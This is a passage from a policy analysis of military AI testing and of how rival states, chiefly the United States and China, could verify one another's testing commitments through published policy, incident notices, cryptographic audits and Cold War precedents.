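A defence bill in the Senate would write some of the directive's testing protocols for fully autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Passing the bill would do more to hold American testing standards in place than the Declaration has done, though a later Congress could still change the law.

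### Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea

Other endorsers are a better test of the Declaration's effect, because they did not write it. Britain has published the most detailed rules of the three in JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, which supplied several steps of the drone example. The Declaration could have influenced JSP 936, which came out a year after the revised version. But Britain would probably have written something like it anyway, because its purpose is to put into practice ethical principles that the ministry adopted in June 2022, before either the Declaration or the first REAIM summit.

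In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue that the new British government should invest in "mandatory testing and transparency around implementation". In JSP 936, the ministry already tells defence teams to test. Cole and Wilkinson may be calling for mandatory testing anyway because, although the ministry has published its rules, outsiders have little information on how consistently its teams follow them.

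Meanwhile, spending is growing, and Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain plans to put more than $6.6 billion into autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its models on battlefield data. The data could also help testers, who usually lack footage from a real war, if they keep some of it out of training.

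Britain also relies heavily on American technology. If the Pentagon tests a system less, an ally that buys it must either accept weaker evidence or pay for its own testing. Looser American testing can therefore lower standards in countries that never decided to lower their own, even without any rivalry between them and the United States.

The Netherlands and South Korea founded the REAIM summits and have pressed other states to turn principles into practice. Yet neither appears to have a public rulebook on testing military AI as detailed as Britain's, or to have announced a testing rule that it credits to REAIM or the Declaration. Both countries have binding laws on AI safety, but the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, makes a similar exception. Their armed forces may have strict internal rules,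 since ministries often keep such rules private. But the public has no way to see how REAIM has affected testing by the two governments most committed to it.

If the commitments have had a real effect anywhere, it is probably in smaller states that had no policy before they endorsed the Declaration. These states may have started legal reviews or sent engineers to learn from allies after joining its working groups, but few publish enough to confirm it.

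### What is known about Chinese testing?

In February 2022 China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, put new general regulations on testing military equipment into effect. Official summaries describe performance tests, then trials under combat conditions, then checks on equipment already in service. This resembles the American and British sequence from laboratory to field to monitoring. The regulations predate the Call to Action by a year, so China's endorsement of it did not cause them.

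These rules cover equipment in general and do not show how China tests AI. A summary of the stages does not reveal how many test runs a targeting model needs, who can waive them or whether the testers are independent of the people who want the weapon. China has no public counterpart to GAO that reports how many military testing posts are empty. Only insiders can know whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tightened or cut its testing since 2023.

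This makes comparison lopsided. Most of the evidence of American shortcomings exists because American auditors looked for them and published their findings. The evidence does not show whether the United States tests better or worse than China, although a count of public failures would make the United States look worse.

### Was the American loosening a response to China?

Officials gave different reasons for different decisions. Hegseth did not mention China or any other rival in the memorandum on the test office. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) described the cuts as a way to save money, and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that they came as the Pentagon was trying to shrink its whole workforce by 5 to 8 per cent. Less scrutiny has the same effect on a weapon whatever the reason for it, but by the definition used here the cuts were probably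 not corner-cutting, because nothing suggests that the office would have kept its staff without pressure from a rival.

Rivalry is much more prominent in the January strategy. Hegseth refers to an "AI arms race" and wants to build on America's lead over its "adversaries", though he never names China. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised without announcement in April 2026, similarly justifies more autonomy by citing the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. If the strategy leads programmes to skip tests they would otherwise have run, that would be corner-cutting in the full sense.

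But these documents refer to how fast rivals are advancing, and do not claim that China tests its systems less. The American advisory commission on AI had predicted some years earlier that it would. A fast Chinese programme could still be well tested. So even where fear of a rival plays a part, it is a fear of falling behind, and Hegseth has offered no public evidence that Chinese testing standards have dropped.

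He also wanted to use commercial models sooner, reduce bureaucracy and stop AI companies from restricting lawful military uses of their products, aims that have little to do with any rival. Arms Control Today reported that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon put heavy pressure on the AI company Anthropic, an American supplier, after it refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

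China's conduct might justify buying AI faster, but it is a poor reason to have fewer people check whether the AI works, particularly if speed is supposed to come from learning quickly in the field. Where the reasons for having fewer checkers were domestic, a Chinese promise to test carefully would not have changed the decision, even if Washington had believed it.

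## Could rivals tell whether such a promise is kept?

Congress's auditors found the gaps in American testing by reading the Pentagon's records and questioning its staff. Chinese and American officials cannot do that in each other's capitals. But a promise to test restrains a rival only if the rival believes it, and governments that deal with each other repeatedly have reason to be honest only if cheating is discovered soon enough. Each government therefore needs to learn about the other's testing, either by watching from outside or by persuading the other to disclose some information.

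In arms control, "verification" means checking whether a government keeps its word, rather than whether engineers built a system to its specification.

### Why testing is hard to see

Inspectors can count missile silos, which stay in one place, appear in satellite photographs and have no obvious civilian use. A recognition model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can copy any number of times and replace overnight. Even an engineer who took a drone apart could not tell whether its model had completed 300 clean test runs or 3,000, because running a model on test images does not normally alter it. The main evidence of a test is the records and the memories of the people who ran it.

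Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that AI is generally hard to inspect because even experts often cannot read the code that machine learning produces, the software runs without any visible sign, and states keep it secret. The inspectors in his proposal have a fairly simple task. They determine whether AI can control a particular function, such as firing a weapon, by tracing where the firing mechanism gets its instructions. He leaves rules on the thoroughness of testing to other researchers. Those rules are harder to check because an inspector has to judge whether the tests were good enough as well as whether they happened.

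The obvious evidence that a state has kept its promise is its test record, but sharing that record is dangerous. A full record for the drone in the earlier example might show that its model misses vehicles under one kind of netting and mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk. An enemy who read it would hide its vehicles under that netting. Careful testing also finds more weaknesses, so the states that test most carefully have the most to lose by sharing their records.

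Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed inspectors on the ground, who might also spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley is concerned with monitoring the computers that train advanced AI, but the conflict between assurance and secrecy is sharper for testing, because the document that shows a system was tested carefully often also lists its weaknesses.

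A rival that watched the drones instead of checking the test records would learn about their reliability, but only indirectly about how well they had been tested, since a state that skipped its tests may have built a good drone by luck. Even reliability would be hard to judge. Suppose the rival could watch 1,000 flights and recognise every failure. A drone that just meets the 1-in-1,000 standard would fail once on average. A drone that fails once in 333 flights, about the worst rate consistent with 1,000 test runs without a failure, would fail three times on average. If the rival treated three or more failures as proof of corner-cutting, it would wrongly accuse the owner of the better drone about 8 per cent of the time and miss the worse drone about 42 per cent of the time.

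The difficulty of verification also hurts honest states. In the stag hunt, a government that tests wants its rival to know, but it has no easy way to prove it. A government that doesn't test can make the same claim, and Lawfare notes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

### What a state could show

It is difficult to check whether a state has kept a promise about any software-based military capability, but Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think several methods could work. Testing options differ in what they reveal and in how easily a state could abuse them.

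| Option | What a rival would learn | Cost in secrecy | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test policy | The rules and who may waive them | Very low | Ignore or waive the rules in private |
| Share test methods | How testers design and score a test | Low for general methods, high for enemy tactics and decoys | Share good methods and use worse ones |
| Exchange observers or visits | That a test range exists and how one test went | Moderate to high | Stage a test it knows the system will pass |
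| Notify incidents | Some failures, with an official explanation | Moderate | Stay silent, or blame the operator |
| Third-party certification | That an outsider judged the testing sufficient | High towards the certifier, low towards the rival | Pick a friendly certifier or submit a different model |
| Technical proof | That a given model got a given score on a given test | Low in theory | Choose an easy test or field another model |

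Horowitz and Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), favour the less demanding options. States could publish how they test without revealing what their weapons can do, much as the United States promotes strict legal reviews without releasing the reviews themselves. They could also agree on international standards for good testing. Horowitz and Scharre admit that nobody could enforce or verify such standards, but think like-minded states could unite around them. For the drone, a standard might require that a model approved for use at night has passed a test on night images, which would at least remove an excuse for skipping that test.

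Horowitz and Scharre add that public statements about testing are more credible when a country also invests heavily in test institutions. Outsiders can track money and staff more easily than test runs. Chinese analysts can read about the cuts to the Pentagon's test office, but American analysts have no comparable information about the PLA. Published policy is therefore much better evidence in a country where auditors, legislators and reporters can contradict it. A rule that both sides publish their policies would leave Washington knowing less about Chinese testing than Beijing knows about American testing.

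Paragraph 23 of the Pathways to Action mentions visits, which would partly correct this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspecting data centres and chip factories needs no new technology and has plenty of precedent. But inspections take many people and cannot be continuous. An observer who watched the drone fly on Monday would know nothing about the model its owner installed on Tuesday. The same paper cites a four-level scale of AI audits whose top level is meant to catch active deception through short-notice inspections and destructive testing of hardware samples. The scale's designers called the highest level of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

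Incident notices are most useful when the recipient can check some of them. If a drone strays over a border, the neighbour's radar operators see it and can compare the official explanation with their own data. A government that explains these incidents honestly gives its neighbour some reason to believe its reports of incidents the neighbour did not see. The new US-China incident channel could work like this. It would not help much with a failure deep inside one country, which the government could hide.

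Certification requires the most trust. The certifier needs the model, the test images and the results, and no existing body is trusted by both Washington and Beijing with weapons software. Mittelsteadt suggests limiting the damage from inspections by dividing a system into zones that inspectors may examine and zones that stay closed. A state could treat its paperwork similarly, showing a certifier the number of test runs, the conditions, the date of the last update and the name of the official who approved the system, while blacking out the description of each failure. The certifier could then notice that a night test was missing, but could not detect a forged log.

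Forgery requires accomplices, however, so people are a useful source of evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check claims about AI, along with human audits, software audit trails and evidence from hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively ready for use because they need no complex technology. They add that the effectiveness of these methods depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A shortened test programme involves testers, contractors and managers, any of whom may object. In January 2001 an anonymous letter and a recording exposed a V-22 squadron commander who had told Marines to falsify maintenance records. But that letter went to Americans, whereas a tester who told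 a foreign government about a weapon's flaws would risk a long prison sentence or worse. Rivals would therefore still rely mostly on their spies.

### Can a computer prove that a test took place?

Cryptography can partly resolve the conflict between proof and secrecy. One tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis produce a hash of 64 characters. An inspector could keep a hash of the drone's software and later use it to check whether anyone had altered the software, without reading the code.

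In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) combined hashes with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose operator cannot look inside. The owner of an AI model sends in the model and an independent auditor sends in the test questions, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. The test runs inside, and the computer's secure hardware then signs a certificate that contains the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The certificate goes into a public log, and a user can later check that the model in service has the hash on the certificate.

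Their prototype worked, but it was slow and expensive. They gave a small language model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4 per cent on a knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the full version on an ordinary graphics chip. By their own price table, processing the same amount of text cost about 48 times as much in the sealed environment as on the graphics chip, and it took about 110 times as long. They expect that a finished version on suitable chips might cost only about five times as much as ordinary processing. They also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such certificates after an accident to prove that the car was running the model that had passed its audit. An army could use them in the same way to prove which model a drone was running.

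The first difficulty for rival states is trusting the hardware. Both parties in the prototype have to trust Amazon, which supplied the sealed environment, and the PLA is unlikely to. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the test on several makers' hardware so that each side can choose which certificate to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers such methods nearly solved in theory for basic tests but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic overall but would be surprised if industry's tools gave the protection that states demand in arms control.

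Better chips would not stop a state from choosing which results to show. A model that fails once in 500 runs has about a 13.5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs cleanly. Suppose its owner runs ten separate batches of 1,000 and publishes a certificate only for a clean one. The chance that at least one batch is clean is

$$1 - (1 - 0.135)^{10} \approx 0.77$$

The owner could usually produce a genuine certificate for a model that fails twice as often as the 1-in-1,000 standard allows. Requiring the owner to log every attempt would not prevent this, because it could rehearse on its own computers first. The rival could prevent rehearsal by supplying a secret set of test images. But it could then fill one set with vehicles under netting and the next with vehicles in shadow, and learn from the scores where the model is weak. Giving the rival more control over the test therefore makes the result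 more convincing to it but also reveals more about the model.

Certificates also cover only the testing done on a computer. They cannot show whether the officer at the screen approves every box within two seconds, or whether the camera works in dust. Each update changes the hash, so a model that changes monthly needs a new certificate every month. Daley warns that a series of such reports can reveal how a laboratory works. An army's series would show how often its engineers retrain their models, and an enemy might infer from a gap that something had gone wrong.

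Most research on these techniques focuses on large AI projects. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of checks, ranging from security features inside chips to national spying, and think states could eventually become confident in them. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The checks are also meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, far more than a model that recognises vehicles needs. The technical work may therefore help first with the large commercial models that armed forces adapt for planning and intelligence, and last with the software inside weapons.

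### Warships in plain view

Some earlier promises between rivals worked reasonably well without elaborate inspections. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

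The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at its ships. Each navy also gave notice of dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they sailed. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them.

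By rough American counts, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 a year after the agreement. The agreement does not explain the whole decline, since relations between the two governments also improved generally in the early 1970s. It held up fairly well in October 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. But it did not end deliberate confrontation, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage.

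Monitoring was easy because the other navy was always there when a captain broke a rule. Officers could photograph a breach from their own deck, so neither side had to give the other access to its bases or records. The rules described particular acts, so an officer could usually tell whether one had occurred. Both navies also had a reason to comply, because a collision could kill sailors on both ships.

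Little of this applies to a test range, where no rival is present, but much more of it applies to how autonomous systems behave when they meet in the open. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model, and point out that rivals can observe a drone's conduct without seeing its code. Such an agreement could encourage testing indirectly. If drones had to stay 500 metres from a rival's ships, a navy would need to test that its drones did so, and the rival would tell it if they did not. The annual meetings would also suit such an agreement, because engineers and officers can discuss a malfunction more calmly than foreign ministers can.

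The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The United States and China also signed maritime agreements, in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. Clear rules and easy observation are not enough if one side sees an advantage in confrontation.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. It was a political commitment with no inspectors, and such theft is as hard for outsiders to observe as testing is.

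Private security firms did much of the monitoring. American companies were already paying them to find intruders in company networks, and the firms could publish their findings without exposing American intelligence methods. In June 2016 one of them, FireEye, reported that 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests were breaking into about 90 per cent fewer networks than two years earlier.

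The pledge is unlikely to explain most of the decline, which began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking that May, and by the summer of 2015 Washington was threatening sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from stealing secrets for private clients. Some of the hacking probably became harder to detect, or passed from the army to the civilian intelligence service and its contractors. FireEye pointed to China's reforms, public exposure of the hacking and American pressure.

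The restraint also did not last. CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was publicly saying that China had gone well beyond what the two governments had agreed. That December, American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies and their suppliers, and officials described the campaign as a breach of the promise.

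The case still shows that private observers can monitor a promise about hidden conduct if that conduct leaves evidence with the victim. Stealing a file leaves such evidence because the file passes through the victim's network. But the people endangered by a skipped test have no evidence of it until the system fails, and even then they see the failure but not the reason for it.

The closest military equivalent to a security firm's evidence is a captured weapon. If engineers recovered the recognition model from a crashed drone, they could test it on their own images and measure how often it mistook an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. They could publish what they learned about the model's quality, as independent investigators already do with the components of weapons found on battlefields. The engineers still couldn't tell how many runs the drone's owner had completed. In peacetime there would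 be few wrecks to study, and an owner could design the drone to erase its software.

The cyber pledge also carried a threat of penalties, which a promise about testing lacks. Washington had sanctions ready and could name the companies that had lost secrets. A government that accused a rival of insufficient testing would have a much vaguer complaint.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States once shared a safety method with the Soviet Union without asking for anything in return. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the principle in a speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, partly so that Soviet officials would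 hear of it. The United States kept the details of the mechanism secret.

The Americans could not check whether the Soviet Union adopted the lock, but they did not need to, because Moscow had its own reasons to want one. A rogue Soviet officer with a working bomb would have endangered the Soviet leadership as well as Americans. The Soviet Union did develop strong controls over its weapons, though it is hard to say how much American openness contributed.

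Washington became more cautious with others. It reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks in the 1990s. After 2001, it decided not to give Pakistan the full technology, partly because the details of a good lock can reveal how the weapon works.

This is the best precedent for sharing test methods. In the game, a government that already loses a lot from failures needs help with testing more than reassurance, so it will use a good method even without an agreement. Software that warns of missile attack is the clearest case. An American engineer who knew a better way to estimate how often it gives false alarms would make Americans safer by publishing it, because a false alarm in China could set off an attack that kills them.

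But engineers install a lock on a nuclear weapon only once, and it then works even if a later commander is impatient. Testing military AI takes time again after every update. A government that skips tests because it is in a hurry already knows how to run them, so better instructions won't make it do so. McNaughton's speech also gave the Soviet side little evidence that American weapons really had locks, so sharing a method does not by itself reassure a rival.

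### Does openness help the less careful side?

A government that tests carefully may object that this openness helps a careless rival, which learns how to make its own weapons work and where the careful side's weapons are weak, while offering little in exchange. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that adversaries may field more effective AI if efforts to spread good testing succeed. Each government then has to decide whether a rival's reliable weapons worry it more than unreliable ones would.

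Whether a state should help make a rival's military AI more accurate depends on the system. Everyone should want a rival's missile-warning software to be accurate. A targeting model that recognises tanks better will spare more ambulances, but it will also destroy more tanks, so the army that owns those tanks may reasonably refuse to help. That army could still share general statistical methods, such as the rule of three, which is already in textbooks, or a way to count independent runs, which reveals nothing about its tanks. It would have reason to withhold a library of decoys that fooled the model, because the rival could use it to improve the model's targeting.

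There is also a reply from the earlier game. Shared methods can make testing faster, and faster testing leaves less to gain by skipping it. With $d = 0.5$ and $s = 2$, a state gained 0.5 by cutting corners against a rival that tested, because it got $a = 3$ from fielding first. Suppose better methods halve the time a full test takes on both sides, so that the gain from fielding first falls from 3 to 1.5 and the loss from being second falls from 6 to 3. A state that cuts corners alone now gets

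$$1.5 - 0.5 - 2 = -1$$

Each side now does better to test if its rival does. It would still cut corners against a rival that did the same, because a payoff of −4.5 is better than −5, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. This change didn't require either side to see the other's records. However, the benefit depends on both sides using the faster methods to test fully, and either could instead use them to shorten its schedule and test as little as before.

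The objection is stronger against sharing test results, because a government that publishes its failures, as American auditors do, gives its enemies useful information. It accepts this partly because its own troops and voters need to know. When the disclosures are aimed at a rival, it makes sense to release them in stages and stop if the rival does not respond.

### What people are proposing now

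The most prominent recent proposals came from a US-China expert dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. In September 2026, Brookings published recommendations by its own Melanie Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang in *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to ban AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has publicly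 endorsed the proposals.

None of the measures AsiaOne describes concerns testing, but Jiang's call for a definition addresses a weakness that promises about testing share. He fears that the two countries will use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy, and they could use "rigorous testing" the same way.

The hotline would carry notices of incidents, but its value depends on somebody answering quickly, because an automated cyber exchange could be over in minutes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military line is useful, AsiaOne reports, because Chinese officials refused American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

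Others have suggested that rivals discuss testing directly. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend that technical experts exchange testing protocols and ways of attacking their own systems, without binding commitments and separately from disputes over chips. Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models is similar. A press article, *MAD problem*, describes a variant in which the two countries agree on common measures of dangerous behaviour but keep their results private. It cites Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who warns that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from information that helps develop AI. Withholding the results partly addresses this problem, but each side must then trust that the other ran the tests.

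Even supporters of US-China talks on military AI have modest expectations. CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject for talks between the two countries, but says talks can at best help keep AI from setting off crises and help leaders stop a slide into conflict. Lonergan reached a similar judgement in War on the Rocks, writing after the September summit but before the exchange due by November. She sees more promise in such talks than in arms control, since great powers have little interest in arms control and cheating on AI would be hard to detect.

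Lonergan's evidence comes mainly from the Cold War. The United States used its hotline to Moscow, set up in 1963, to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline later led to permanent risk reduction centres, whose role grew in 2013 to include cyber crises. In October 2016, Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election. These measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a successor to the Helsinki Final Act. Lonergan also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself.

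She argues that once rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can serve as an early warning. This is especially useful for testing. Suppose China and the United States sent each other a short paper every year on who must approve a military AI system and who may waive a test. Neither could confirm that the other followed its paper. But if one side stopped sending it, or quietly removed the independent testers from it, the other would have reason to ask why.

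Such signals are easy to misread. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation in the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute to show restraint. The Chinese team thought the carrier had moved to a better position for an attack. Rivals could misread the announcement of a large new test range in the same way, since a country that plans to field many more weapons also needs somewhere to test them.

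Daley suggests running joint technical trials before governments take fixed positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises. A trial of a testing commitment could use a commercial vehicle-recognition model that neither army uses. Engineers from two rival countries would agree what counts as an independent test run, and then one team would try to pass off a poorly tested version as a well tested one. Both sides would learn which kinds of evidence a determined cheat can fake without exposing any of their weapons.
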